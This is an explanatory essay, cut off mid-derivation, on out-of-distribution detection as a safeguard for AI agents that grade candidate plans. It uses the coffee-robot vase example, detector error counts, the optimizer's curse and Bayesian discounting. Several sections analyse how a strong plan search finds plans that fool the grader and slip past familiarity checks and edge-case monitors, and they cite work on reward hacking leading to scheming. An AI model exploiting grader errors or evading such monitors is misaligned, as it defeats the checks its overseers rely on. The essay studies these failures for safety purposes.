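# Detecting when a plan lies outside the training distribution

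## What it means for a plan to be in distribution

Out-of-distribution detection means detecting when an input to a machine-learning system is unlike its training examples. Most research on it deals with images. For example, if a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs receives a photograph of an airplane, a separate procedure has to detect that neither label fits. AI safety researchers care about the same task for plans. A plan here is any course of action that an AI agent considers before it acts, whether a list of actions, a predicted trajectory or a description in words. An agent that chooses among plans needs a way to grade them, and people can trust the grades only for kinds of plans for which someone has checked the grades.

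Suppose a household robot has one part that proposes plans, perhaps thousands for a single errand, and another part, the grader, that scores each plan against a set of criteria called a rubric. The grader is a neural network that learned from human ratings. Its developers compare its scores with people's judgements on 5,000 further plans from the same source and find close agreement. They then know that the grader works on plans like those 5,000, but they know rather little about how it treats any other plan.

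A model's training distribution is the probability distribution that produced its training examples. A plan is out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from those examples in a way that could make the model's learned judgements wrong. Distribution shift occurs when a system's inputs differ from the ones it learned on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists this among its research problems and uses a cleaning robot as the running example. The problem is how designers could make sure that the robot recognizes an environment unlike its training environment and behaves robustly there.

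One proposed safeguard concentrates on the recognizing. Alongside the grader, the agent runs a second procedure that measures how far each plan lies from the training distribution. Write *G*(*p*) for the grade of plan *p* and *d*(*p*) for its distance. The rule is then:

act on *p* only if *G*(*p*) ≥ *g* and *d*(*p*) ≤ *m*,

where *g* is the lowest acceptable grade and *m* the largest acceptable distance. If no plan passes, the agent does nothing, falls back on some routine that people already trust, or asks for help.

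Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a rule of this shape for robots. Their robot has a world model, a learned model that predicts what its actions would lead to, and a learned safety score ℓ, which is positive when a predicted state looks safe. They also train several extra predictors on the same data from different starting parameters, and use the disagreement among them as a measure *u* of how little the world model knows about a given step. A predicted state counts as a failure whenever

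min{ℓ, κ(ε − *u*)} < 0,

where ε is the largest disagreement they allow and κ is a positive scaling constant. The minimum matters here. If the robot added the two terms, a very high safety score could make up for any amount of unfamiliarity, and a safety score that is very high by mistake is the main thing the familiarity condition exists to stop.

### The coffee robot and the vase

A grader that agrees with people on thousands of plans can still fail on the next one, because its training data may not determine how to judge it. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda on how AI systems should handle unfamiliar situations, gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. After the robot's release, there is a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is compatible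 with all three.

Suppose there are three candidate graders, *c*, *c* − 10*v* and *c* + 10*v*, where *c* is the quality of the coffee and *v* is the number of vases broken. In every training example *v* is zero, so the three graders give identical scores and the developers cannot use these examples to choose among them. More data from counters without vases would not help. Now the robot compares two plans. Reaching straight across the counter makes coffee of quality 9 and breaks the vase, while going around makes coffee of quality 8 and leaves the vase whole. The grader *c* scores the direct route higher, 9 to 8. The grader *c* − 10*v* scores the direct route −1 and the other route 8, so a robot that follows it goes around. The grader *c* + 10*v* scores them 19 and 8, which gives a robot that follows it a reason to look for vases to break.

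The training distribution determines how people rate a plan only for plans that had some chance of occurring, and a plan that breaks a vase had none. A neural network will still output a number for that plan, but the number depends on such things as the architecture and the random starting weights. Saying that the grader generalizes badly seems slightly inaccurate, since the data contain no answer to generalize.

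Plaut grants that adding vases to the training data would handle the vase case, but doubts that it would solve the general problem, because developers of a general-purpose agent cannot cover every situation in advance, and some situations become possible only after training ends. Better ratings would not help either, since every rating in Plaut's training set can be correct and still leave open how the agent should treat the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a different failure, in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because cleaning goes faster that way. The fault there lies in an objective that leaves out the vase, an omission that a careful reader of the objective might have spotted.

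A familiarity check is appealing because it can flag a vase that was absent from the grader's training data without having to judge whether breaking vases is bad. That looks much easier than grading the plan, but it is unclear how much easier it is. The counter also differs from the training counters in the color of the mugs, the angle of the light and the date on the newspaper, and a detector that flags all of these will stop the robot from ever making coffee. To flag the vase and ignore the newspaper, the detector needs some way to tell which differences could matter to a person, and that is close to the knowledge that the grader lacks.

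### Four things that can be familiar

"In distribution" can refer to the plan's actions, its predicted consequences, the grader's own training examples, or the reasons behind a model's prediction. A plan can easily be in distribution in one of these senses but not in another.

The plan to reach across the counter is in distribution if we consider only its actions, because the arm made the same movements in a thousand training runs. But the plan is predicted to leave broken china on the floor, and no training run ended that way, so the plan is outside the distribution if we consider its predicted consequences.

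An example from Seo and colleagues suggests that a detector should consider a plan's actions as well as their predicted consequences. A simulated car has to avoid two regions, a grey circle and a purple rectangle, and its world model was trained on images in which the car never drives into the rectangle. When the world model predicts a run that does enter the rectangle, the predicted car suddenly jumps out to a safe position. Every predicted image then resembles a training image, so a detector that checks only the predicted outcome will pass the plan, and the real car will drive into the rectangle. Seo and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the transition, meaning the action together with the state in which the car takes it. Steering left at a particular spot can be unfamiliar to the model even when steering left and the road are each familiar.

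The grader may be trained on a much narrower set of examples than the world model. A world model might learn from years of video that includes plenty of vases, while the grader learned from a few thousand rated plans without any. The predicted image of the broken vase is then sharp and correct, because vases are within the world model's training distribution, but the grade is still worthless. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on how robots can carry a person's intent over to new settings, describes such a failure, in which a reward function trained on paintbrush demonstrations may assign arbitrary values to states that contain molding clay, even where the two objects play the same role in the task.

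Distance from the grader's examples seems the most direct of the measures so far for deciding whether to trust a grade, but it is not enough on its own. In the car example, the safety score is based on the world model's false prediction. That prediction is close to the grader's examples, so the plan may well score as safe.

A plan can look normal from outside even when the reasons behind it have changed. Suppose the robot's plan ends with its camera facing a clear part of the counter, with the wreckage out of view. The world model predicts an image of a clean counter. In training, that image appeared because the counter was clean, but here it appears because of where the camera points. Researchers in mechanistic anomaly detection try to flag an output that a model produced for a different reason than it did on trusted examples, even when the output looks normal.

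### How different a plan has to be

Nearly every plan differs from all the plans in the training set. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ action sequences, and any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. "In distribution" therefore has to mean "similar enough to the training plans", and someone has to choose a similarity measure and a cut-off.

Image researchers have struggled with the same choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs in steps. At the second step, the classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13 percent, but it still labelled more than 80 percent of the photographs correctly. The researchers found no clear way to decide whether those photographs should count as OOD. They argue that, strictly, only the training data are unambiguously in distribution.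 They also mention a cleaner definition, which counts a set of inputs as OOD if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen level. But that definition applies to sets, so an agent can't use it to judge the single plan it is about to carry out.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, formally defines the two kinds of shift that are usually distinguished. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), differs between training and test, but the distribution of correct labels for a given input, *P*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Under semantic shift, the test data have labels that never occurred in training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), another benchmark, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, since "dog" is still the correct label. For plans, a dim kitchen is a covariate shift. The vase is closer to a semantic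 shift, though the analogy is loose because a grader outputs a score and has no list of classes that could lack "broken vase".

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives two definitions of an out-of-distribution (OOD) sample. The standard definition is a sample from a distribution different from the training distribution, where the meaning of "distribution" depends on the application. The other is a sample to which the model cannot, or should not, generalize. The second definition fits the grading of plans better, but it is harder to test for because someone must already know which plans the grader is competent to judge.

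Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the standard definition and distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. This is a serious concern for plans, because a detector's success on blurred images is very little evidence that it will work on plans involving vases.

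### Familiar is not safe

Even a perfect test of whether a plan is familiar would not show whether it is safe. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. A robot that had done this on fifty maintenance visits would have ample experience of both the action and its result, a dark building. The same plan would be dangerous on an ordinary working day with people in the elevators, and a detector would catch it only if its distance measure included the maintenance schedule.

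Conversely, a plan to carry the coffee through a newly built doorway may be unlike anything in training and still do no harm.

Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right, {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}, where *f* is the model and Ω(*x*) is the correct answer for *x*. This set only partly overlaps with the in-distribution set. A familiarity check therefore rejects the model's correct answers on OOD inputs and accepts its wrong answers on in-distribution ones.

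They then measured the gap on 27 OOD image sets with two network architectures, using the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector. The detector caught a median of less than 93 percent of the classifier's errors on images of novel classes, the kind of OOD data most favorable to it. It did worse on covariate shifts and on adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier fail.

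The 7 percent figure does not transfer to planning agents, because it depends on the mix of familiar and novel images in the test set. Suppose the set has 100 of each, the classifier errs on 8 of the familiar images, and all 100 novel images count as errors. A perfect detector then misses 8 of the 108 errors, or about 7 percent, and that share rises if there are fewer novel images. In planning, too, the errors a perfect detector misses are the model's ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, which better OOD detection cannot reduce. A grader that wrongly approves one familiar plan in a hundred will still do so after any familiarity check is added.

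### Detectors and their errors

A detector scores how far a plan is from the training distribution and flags the plan when the score exceeds a threshold, the limit *m* in the rule above. A missed detection is an OOD plan that the detector fails to flag, and a false alarm is an in-distribution plan that it flags. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as these made-up counts for 100 OOD plans and 900 in-distribution plans show.

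| Limit on distance | OOD plans flagged | OOD plans passed (missed detections) | In-distribution plans flagged (false alarms) | In-distribution plans passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 |
| Loose | 60 | 40 | 27 | 873 |

With the strict limit, the detector misses 10 percent of the OOD plans and blocks 20 percent of the ordinary ones. With the loose limit, it misses 40 percent and blocks 3 percent. Only a third of the 270 plans flagged under the strict limit are OOD. If only 10 in 1,000 plans were OOD, the same detector would flag about 9 of them along with 198 ordinary plans, and a person reviewing the flags would probably stop reading them carefully.

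Seo and colleagues describe the same trade-off in setting the limit, where too strict a threshold makes the robot overcautious and too loose a threshold lets OOD steps through. They set theirs by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to choose a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. It guarantees that an in-distribution step falls under the threshold with at least a probability that the user picks, such as 95 percent. This controls false alarms but doesn't bound missed detections. Bounding those would be difficult because it would require labelled OOD examples, which Seo and colleagues assume they don't have.

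To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD case above a random in-distribution one. Suppose three OOD plans have distances 3, 6 and 9, and four in-distribution plans have distances 1, 2, 4 and 5. The OOD plan has the larger distance in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

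In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of only 0.537 on a task that looks easy. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's features for an image lie from the average for each known class, adjusted for the features' spread. Training had not required the network to learn any feature that separates dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its internal representation. Training a coffee grader likewise doesn't require it to represent vases, so a detector that uses the grader's features may fail to detect one.

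A detector with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at a given threshold. Li and colleagues also set the threshold so that 95 percent of in-distribution images passed. They tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using detectors that rely on the model's confidence in its label. On average, those detectors missed over 60 percent of the OOD images.

The AUROC also describes performance on random cases, but an agent picks the plans with the highest grades. Those grades tend to be overestimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

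### Kinds of evidence

Claims about this safeguard have quite different kinds of support. The coffee robot argument shows that a certain failure is possible and that more data of the same kind cannot remove it. It doesn't show how often a real robot would encounter a situation like the vase.

The calibration guarantee of Seo and colleagues depends on the assumption that the calibration runs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. A detector can satisfy this guarantee and still let every dangerous plan through.

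Experiments provide error rates, but the experimenter decides what counts as OOD. When Li and colleagues selected the features that best exposed one set of OOD images, detection of that set improved, but detection of other sets got markedly worse. A good result on one kind of novelty is therefore weak evidence about another. Most published results also concern photographs that weren't chosen by searching thousands of candidates for the highest score.

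Plaut cites two examples of failure outside the laboratory. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a self-driving car collided with a pedestrian in part because it could not identify a pedestrian crossing away from a normal crosswalk. In a 2018 study, networks that had learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Such cases leave little doubt that distribution shift does harm, but they rarely reveal whether a detector would have raised the alarm in time or how many false alarms it would have raised before then. Not every failure after release is caused by distribution shift. Plaut points out that some faults were present in training but were too rare for anyone to find, and a familiarity check would miss those.

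## Arguments over whether a familiarity check can protect a plan grader

An agent that selects for the highest grade searches many candidate plans and keeps only one. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, a strong enough search of this kind makes a learned grader unsafe, even with a familiarity check.

The argument concerns an agent in which the part that proposes plans, called the actor, has the sole aim of finding the plan that the grader scores highest. Suppose the designers want diamonds. The grade of a plan *p* is then

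*G*(*p*) = *T*(*p*) + *e*(*p*),

where *T*(*p*) is what the plan is really worth to the designers and *e*(*p*) is the grader's error. A plan can reach the top of the ranking because *T* is large or because *e* is large, and the actor has no reason to care which. As long as it compares a few ordinary plans this hardly matters, since the grader's errors on ordinary plans are small. A stronger actor can consider longer and stranger plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

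Among the plans a search considers, there is very probably one that fools the grader, and this seems true even if the grader is extremely careful. Suppose a team of people could spend 5,000 years on each plan before writing down how many diamonds it would produce. Some long sequence of actions would presumably still confuse or impair them so badly that they stop early and write down a huge number. Or suppose the grader is a program that counts diamond crystals in a predicted future. The highest-scoring plan may then be one for which the prediction is wrong, or one that produces something the program wrongly counts as diamond. A more modest goal doesn't seem to help, because a grader for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry has the same weakness. Even if the grader is a purely mathematical function, the search will tend to find inputs on which its output is too high, so the agent doesn't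 have to break into the machine that runs the grader.

Designers might respond with a rule against suspicious plans. They replace *G* with a new function *G*′, where

*G*′(*p*) = *G*(*p*) if *d*(*p*) ≤ *m*, and *G*′(*p*) = −∞ otherwise.

But *G*′ is also a grader, so the actor now looks for plans that *G*′ rates too highly. Those are the plans that look familiar and that the old grader also rates too highly. On this argument, the rule must be right about every plan the actor could come up with, and designers who could write such a rule could have written an adequate grader to begin with.

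That conclusion is somewhat too strong. If a detector wrongly flags a thousand good plans, the system becomes less useful but no less safe, and the detector can safely pass any plan that the grader scores correctly. It only has to catch the plans that the grader badly overrates and that the search can reach. Still, this requirement applies to the worst plan within reach, whereas a detector's published error rates are averages.

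### The optimizer's curse

Picking the best-scoring option leads to disappointment even without anything like cheating. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Analysts estimate the value of several options, such as investments, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. On average, the recommended option turns out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

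The proof is short. Let μ stand for an option's true value and *V* for its estimate. Let *i* be the option with the highest estimate and *j* the option with the highest true value. Then μ*ᵢ* ≤ μ*ⱼ* and *Vᵢ* ≥ *Vⱼ*, so

μ*ᵢ* − *Vᵢ* ≤ μ*ⱼ* − *Vⱼ*.

Option *j* is the same whatever the estimates are, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the decision maker's surprise, therefore averages zero or less.

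Suppose there are three options, all worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, so the option chosen for having it falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject. With 10 million options, it is about 5.3.

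Real options differ in value, which reduces the effect, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixed a simulation error and raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they lie two apart. In the first case, the decision maker still picks the best option 73 percent of the time, so the curse often inflates the forecast without causing a wrong choice.

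These numbers make the curse look fairly mild. If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of half a point on a ten-point scale, a search through 10 million equally good plans overrates the winner by less than three points. The diamond argument depends on errors that are very rare and very large. Suppose that one plan in a million gets a grade of 1,000 on a scale where good plans get 9. Developers who check the grader on 5,000 random plans have about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing one of these plans, so they will probably conclude that the grader works. A search through 10 million plans will include about ten of them. How serious the curse is therefore depends on the grader's rarest and largest errors, and checking random plans reveals almost nothing about those.

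### How many bad plans pass the detector

The same reasoning applies to the detector. Suppose a search goes through 10 million candidates, and 1 in 10,000 fools the grader into giving it a higher grade than any honest plan gets. A detector that misses 1 in 100 of these 1,000 bad plans lets about 10 through. The agent takes the plan with the highest grade among those that pass, so it takes one of those 10.

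The outcome depends heavily on the size of the search, as the table shows for the same grader and the same detector.

| Candidates searched | Plans that fool the grader | Of these, expected to pass the detector | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

To bring the risk in the last row down to 1 percent, the detector could miss no more than about 1 bad plan in 100,000. To confirm a rate that low, developers would have to test the detector on about 300,000 plans known to fool the grader, and it would have to catch every one. Developers who had that many examples would probably use them to train a better grader.

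The figures are invented, and the count could be too high or too low. It assumes that the detector misses 1 percent of the bad plans, regardless of why they fool the grader. But if the detector relies on the grader's features, a plan may well fool both for the same reason. If the miss rate on such plans is 30 percent, 300 remain instead of 10. The count also treats the search as a random sample, but an actor that can follow the grader's gradient may reach a rare bad plan after a few thousand steps, changing the plan slightly each time to raise its score.

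On the other hand, the most overrated plans may also be the strangest. The detector would then catch the worst ones and miss ten that are only slightly overrated, and a good plan with an accurate score might outscore all ten. An agent can also decline to take the top plan. Quantilizers, for example, choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of plans drawn from a trusted distribution. The count still shows that a detector with a fixed miss rate gives less and less protection as the search grows, so anyone who quotes a detection rate for a planning agent should also say how many plans the agent considers.

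### Agents that do not aim at the grade

One reply to the diamond argument is that designers needn't build an agent that aims at the grade. A thought experiment illustrates the alternative. A mother wants her son to take school seriously and can, unrealistically, choose what he cares about. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or about working hard.

In either case the boy begins to study. But suppose he cares about her ratings. As he gets smarter, he notices that she rates his day slightly higher if he spent some of it near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on, so he starts to hang around the gym. If he became vastly smarter, he might discover a bizarre gesture or argument that makes his model of her return a rating in the millions. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to make the gesture, because he can predict that making it isn't work.

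The hard-working boy may still grade plans. He thinks of three ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that seems best, but he isn't searching for whichever plan he would rate highest. If he suspects that a line of thought will end with him fooling himself, he has a reason to drop it, since fooling himself gets no homework done. An agent like him would consider few plans from a fairly ordinary range. By the count above, the chance that a bad plan passes is about 5 in a million with five candidates. His values don't have to be perfect either. A person's liking for candy consists of many small habits, and someone who lost a few of them would still like candy.

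Considering only three plans is not safe in itself. If the plans are good enough to be useful, some process has already selected them very strongly, perhaps years of training that rewarded high-scoring plans. The search through 10 million candidates may have happened during training, where no familiarity check applied.

It is also unclear how to give an agent the intended values. The mother's son might come to value difficult challenges, sign up for harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse marks. Developers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds, reward an agent for plans that produced the pictures, and so teach it to value them. A fair comparison of the two designs has to assume that both the grader and the values are flawed. Both sides agree that small flaws in an agent's values can be harmless, but they disagree about whether the flaws that training is likely to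 produce would be small.

Another answer is that the trouble lies with simple graders that never change. A grader could keep learning, and it could mark a plan down for its methods as well as its results, for instance if the plan looks underhanded. It could also compare each plan with a billion stored patterns, so that no single mistake decides the grade. People may judge plans in a similar way. Such a grader can have flaws as long as the actor can't exploit them. Whether designers could keep a grader ahead of an improving actor is an empirical question, and so far the debate rests mostly on intuition. Information about how the grader works gives an actor an obvious advantage, which remains even if both become more capable at the same rate.

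The reply about values also leaves open who decides that a plan is a cheat. Suppose an agent cares about diamonds, as it understands them, and thinks of a process that uses 0.001 percent less energy, a large saving across enough factories, but leaves impurities in the stones. The agent has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and its training may not provide an answer. If it decides that the product counts, it will think the process is a good idea, but its programmers may think it has exploited an error in its concept of a diamond. Nothing in the agent's own thinking would warn it of this. The coffee robot had the same problem with the vase, so an agent without a separate grader still needs to notice when a concept no longer applies.

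Human experience gives some support to each side. People consider few plans at a time and still fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies, which suggests that even a modest search can turn up ideas that damage the searcher's judgement. In many of these cases, though, someone else designed the idea to win people over. Charitable funders also receive proposals written to impress them, and they respond by evaluating more carefully rather than giving up on evaluation. But unlike funders, who can't design their applicants, the designers of an AI agent can choose whether to build an actor that tries to impress the grader.

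### Four signs of an edge case

If an agent's concepts can stop applying, it would help to have a monitor that notices when this happens. One proposal assumes a grader made up of many separate assessors. Each is a learned model that rates a plan in one respect, such as whether it is helpful, whether it deceives anyone or whether it would lead to a better solar cell. The agent combines the ratings in a way that keeps one very high rating from outweighing a terrible one. An edge case is a situation unlike the training data, in which the assessors' judgements and the agent's concepts start to break down. Four things might give it away:

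- An assessor can output a range of ratings instead of a single number, and the range may become very wide.
- Assessors that normally agree may diverge in a new way. A plan might look extremely helpful and also deceptive, when helpful plans in training were always honest.
- The agent's reward prediction error, which is the difference between how good things turn out and how good it had expected them to be, may flicker between positive and negative as it attends to different aspects of one plan. In a person this would look like feeling torn.
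- The world model may settle on an interpretation of the situation to which it gave a very low probability beforehand, as a confused person might.

Detection seems like the easier part of the problem because a monitor can flag a plan without identifying what is wrong with it. For example, it can detect that the assessors disagree about a plan without any information about vases or diamonds. This is a reasonable ground for optimism, but any such warning sign can be absent even when something is wrong.

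The coffee robot's three candidate graders give similar scores to the detour around the vase, but their scores for the direct route have a standard deviation of about 8.2. A monitor that compared all three would flag the direct route. However, training doesn't necessarily produce all three. If every network in the robot has learned to rate only the coffee, they all give the direct route a 9, and the monitor finds no disagreement. The scores would diverge only if at least one network had learned to penalize breakages. The world model wouldn't help either if it had learned from videos full of vases, because a vase on a counter would resemble its training data.

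The four signs also seem better suited to an agent that stumbles into an edge case than to one whose search favors plans that raise no alarm. If the monitor blocks flagged plans and the actor still aims for the highest grade, the earlier count also applies to the monitor. The proposal is therefore more promising for an agent that considers a few plans for ordinary reasons than for one that aims at the grade, where it only adds another detector that misses some cases.

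### Caution, paralysis and new ideas

If the monitor works and raises an alarm, the simplest response is conservatism: the agent treats an unfamiliar or uncertain plan as a bad one. In the proposal just described, the alarm forces the plan's value below zero, so the agent drops the plan and thinks of something else.

A conservative agent may do nothing because every plan looks too uncertain. In most jobs this is a safe way to fail. It wouldn't be safe for an agent in charge of an aircraft in an emergency, but early agents don't need such jobs, and one that occasionally freezes could still do valuable research. An agent that always freezes is useless, so its makers would presumably loosen the limit on uncertainty gradually until it did useful work, and there is no particular reason to think it would still be safe at that setting. They would need many trials to find out, since 300 plans without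 an accident would let them be 95 percent confident only that the accident rate is below about 1 percent.

Useful plans are often new, which creates pressure to loosen the limit. Byrnes (2025) raises this problem in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, which discusses reinforcement learning, where an agent tries things and a reward function scores the results. If developers use a classifier trained on human-labelled examples as the reward function, Byrnes expects the agent to find and exploit the classifier's odd outputs on unfamiliar inputs. A penalty for leaving the training distribution might reduce this, but it would also stop the agent from coming up with new ideas.

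Suppose the detector in the earlier count misses 1 percent of the bad plans but blocks nearly all the inventive ones, so its makers relax it until half the inventive plans pass. If the miss rate then rises to 10 percent, 100 of the 1,000 bad plans get through instead of 10. How bad this trade-off is depends on how well the distance measure separates the kinds of novelty. A new solar cell can have an unheard-of chemistry but routine steps for making and testing it. A detector that checked only those steps would let the plan through. But some chemistries are poisonous, so the designers would need to know in advance which kinds of novelty are harmless, as in the example of the newspaper and the vase.

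A more ambitious response to an alarm is to work out what the old concept ought to mean in the new situation. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this concept extrapolation. Suppose an agent has learned what human flourishing is from videos of present-day life, and is now considering a future in which some people have merged their brains with computers. The agent can't tell from the videos whether such people are flourishing, and there may be no agreed answer for it to look up. An agent that instead freezes its concept at the end of training may try to stop society from changing, to keep the world similar to the videos.

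The agent could instead ask people for guidance, but they may not be able to understand what it is asking about. When an image classifier is unsure about a photograph, a person can look at the photograph. A planning agent's thoughts may consist of millions of numbers that no one can read, so a simple program that stops the agent and prints them would be of little use. The agent would have to explain itself, and it would do that well only if it wanted to be understood. The wish to ask for guidance is one more learned motive that has to carry over to unfamiliar situations. The supervisor might also be drunk or confused, or the agent might phrase a question to get the answer it prefers. Formal results about asking for help avoid some of these problems by assuming a reliable helper. A familiarity check is supposed to protect people from an agent with the wrong motives, which it can't do if it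 works only when the agent wants to be understood and guided.

No proposal for this step is close to complete. In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes lists two broad plans for giving a future human-like AI good motives. His main worry about one of them is that it seems to clash with continuous learning, distribution shifts and concept extrapolation. He wrote two essays about the problem that year and still felt "quite confused about this topic".

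### Discounting uncertain plans and testing them

Some people with a background in statistics find all this pessimism puzzling, since their field has had a treatment for the optimizer's curse for a long time. Smith and Winkler proposed one along with the diagnosis. The decision maker treats each estimate as noisy evidence and combines it, by Bayes' rule, with a prior, which is a judgement made beforehand about how valuable such options tend to be. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and the estimate *V* has an error with standard deviation σ, both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

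*m* + (*V* − *m*) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The noisier the estimate, the closer this moves it to *m*. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's also used a method of this kind, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The approach is still being developed for other uses. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a version for randomized experiments, where selecting which results to look at biases the measured effects.

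An example from the discussion beneath *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how the adjustment can change a decision. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is marked with the number of coins inside, plus or minus some noise. One box is marked 50 and has almost no noise. On the other nine, the noise is the difference between the rolls of two twenty-sided dice, and the highest number marked is 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets only 45 coins, because all nine noisy boxes hold 45.

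With a prior mean of 45 and a prior standard deviation of 5, the formula turns the 60 into about 49.1, and the decision maker correctly takes the box marked 50. If the prior standard deviation is 8, the 60 becomes 52.4 and the decision maker takes the wrong box. So the remedy works if the prior is about right, and a commenter on the same page reasonably asks where to get such a prior. If all the boxes were equally noisy, the adjustment would shrink every number without changing their order. The adjustment improves the choice only when the decision maker knows which estimates to distrust, and a planning agent has to get this knowledge from something like a familiarity detector.

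People have suggested a more cautious version for AI agents. The agent calculates its uncertainty about a plan's grade and subtracts several standard deviations, say five, from its best estimate. The coffee robot's three candidate graders give the direct route a mean grade of 9, which falls to about −32 after the subtraction. The detour stays at 8 because the graders agree about it, so the robot takes the detour.

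This is more flexible than a fixed limit on distance because the discount shrinks as the agent learns. If the robot asks about the vase and hears that it is on its way to the trash, the uncertainty is gone and the direct route gets its full grade of 9. A similar process could keep promising but risky ideas from being rejected, and people treat such ideas in much the same way. Suppose the best known solar cell has a grade of 8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, or 7 after the discount, while an untried design has an estimated grade of 20 with a standard deviation of 3, or 5 after the discount. The agent doesn't build the new design, but it makes a small sample in a laboratory because the design might be far better. If the test brings the estimate to 17 with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted grade is 12 and the new design wins.

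The size of the discount is the smaller problem. If errors are normally distributed, the largest of 10 million is about 5.3 standard deviations, so subtracting five of them roughly cancels the effect of a search that size. With 10²⁰ candidates, the largest error is about 9.3 standard deviations, so the discount would have to grow with the search, but only slowly.

A more serious objection is that the uncertainty estimate is also learned and has errors that a search can exploit. The discounted grade is high when the agent overrates a plan and is also wrongly confident about it. If the uncertainty estimate is suitably high for 99 percent of the 1,000 plans that fool the grader, the other ten keep a high grade with only a small discount, and the agent picks one of them. A gradual penalty therefore lets through as many of these plans as a threshold would. Bayesian methods don't guarantee good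 uncertainty estimates either, because they spread probability only over the hypotheses that the agent has, so a robot whose hypotheses are all about coffee will be quite certain about how its plan affects a vase.

Testing promising plans is a better suggestion than the discount. A laboratory measurement doesn't share the grader's mistakes, so it will usually reveal when the grader has overrated a design. The agent can also keep the number of tests manageable by saving them for the plans at the top of its list, where the optimizer's curse is worst. Even a test that missed 1 bad plan in 100, independently of the grader and the detector, would reduce the ten bad plans in the count to an expected 0.1.

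For this to work, the test has to be safe and measure what people care about. Choosing a test is a small planning problem, so an agent that misjudges a plan may also misjudge the experiment meant to test it. Some consequences appear only at full scale or can't be undone. A robot can ask about the vase before it reaches across the counter, but a small trial of a new financial system wouldn't show what happens when everybody uses it.

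## Theorems on the limits of out-of-distribution detection

The counts in the previous section were based on an assumed miss rate for the detector. Whether developers could train a detector with a low miss rate is partly a mathematical question, because they can collect any number of familiar plans to train it on but, by definition, have no examples of the unfamiliar plans it must detect.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, state the problem formally. They have images mostly in mind, but the definitions carry over to plans. Let *D*_in be the distribution of familiar plans and *D*_out some distribution of unfamiliar ones. A learning algorithm receives *n* examples from *D*_in and none from *D*_out, and it produces a detector *h* that passes or flags each plan. After release, a fraction α of the plans comes from *D*_out and the rest from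 *D*_in. If both kinds of error count equally, the detector's error rate is

*R*(*h*) = (1 − α) · *F*(*h*) + α · *M*(*h*),

where *F* is the false-alarm rate and *M* is the miss rate.

Learnability is defined for a given set of pairs (*D*_in, *D*_out) that might occur and a given set *H* of detectors that the algorithm may choose from. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm has, for every pair in the set, an expected error rate within ε(*n*) of that of the best detector in *H*, where ε(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The algorithm doesn't have to reach zero error, but it has to come this close to the best detector for whichever *D*_out occurs, using data that contain no information about *D*_out.

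The data contain no information about α either, so the same detector has to be nearly optimal for every α. This leads to a necessary condition, which they call the linear condition:

min *R* = (1 − α) · min *F* + α · min *M*, for every α.

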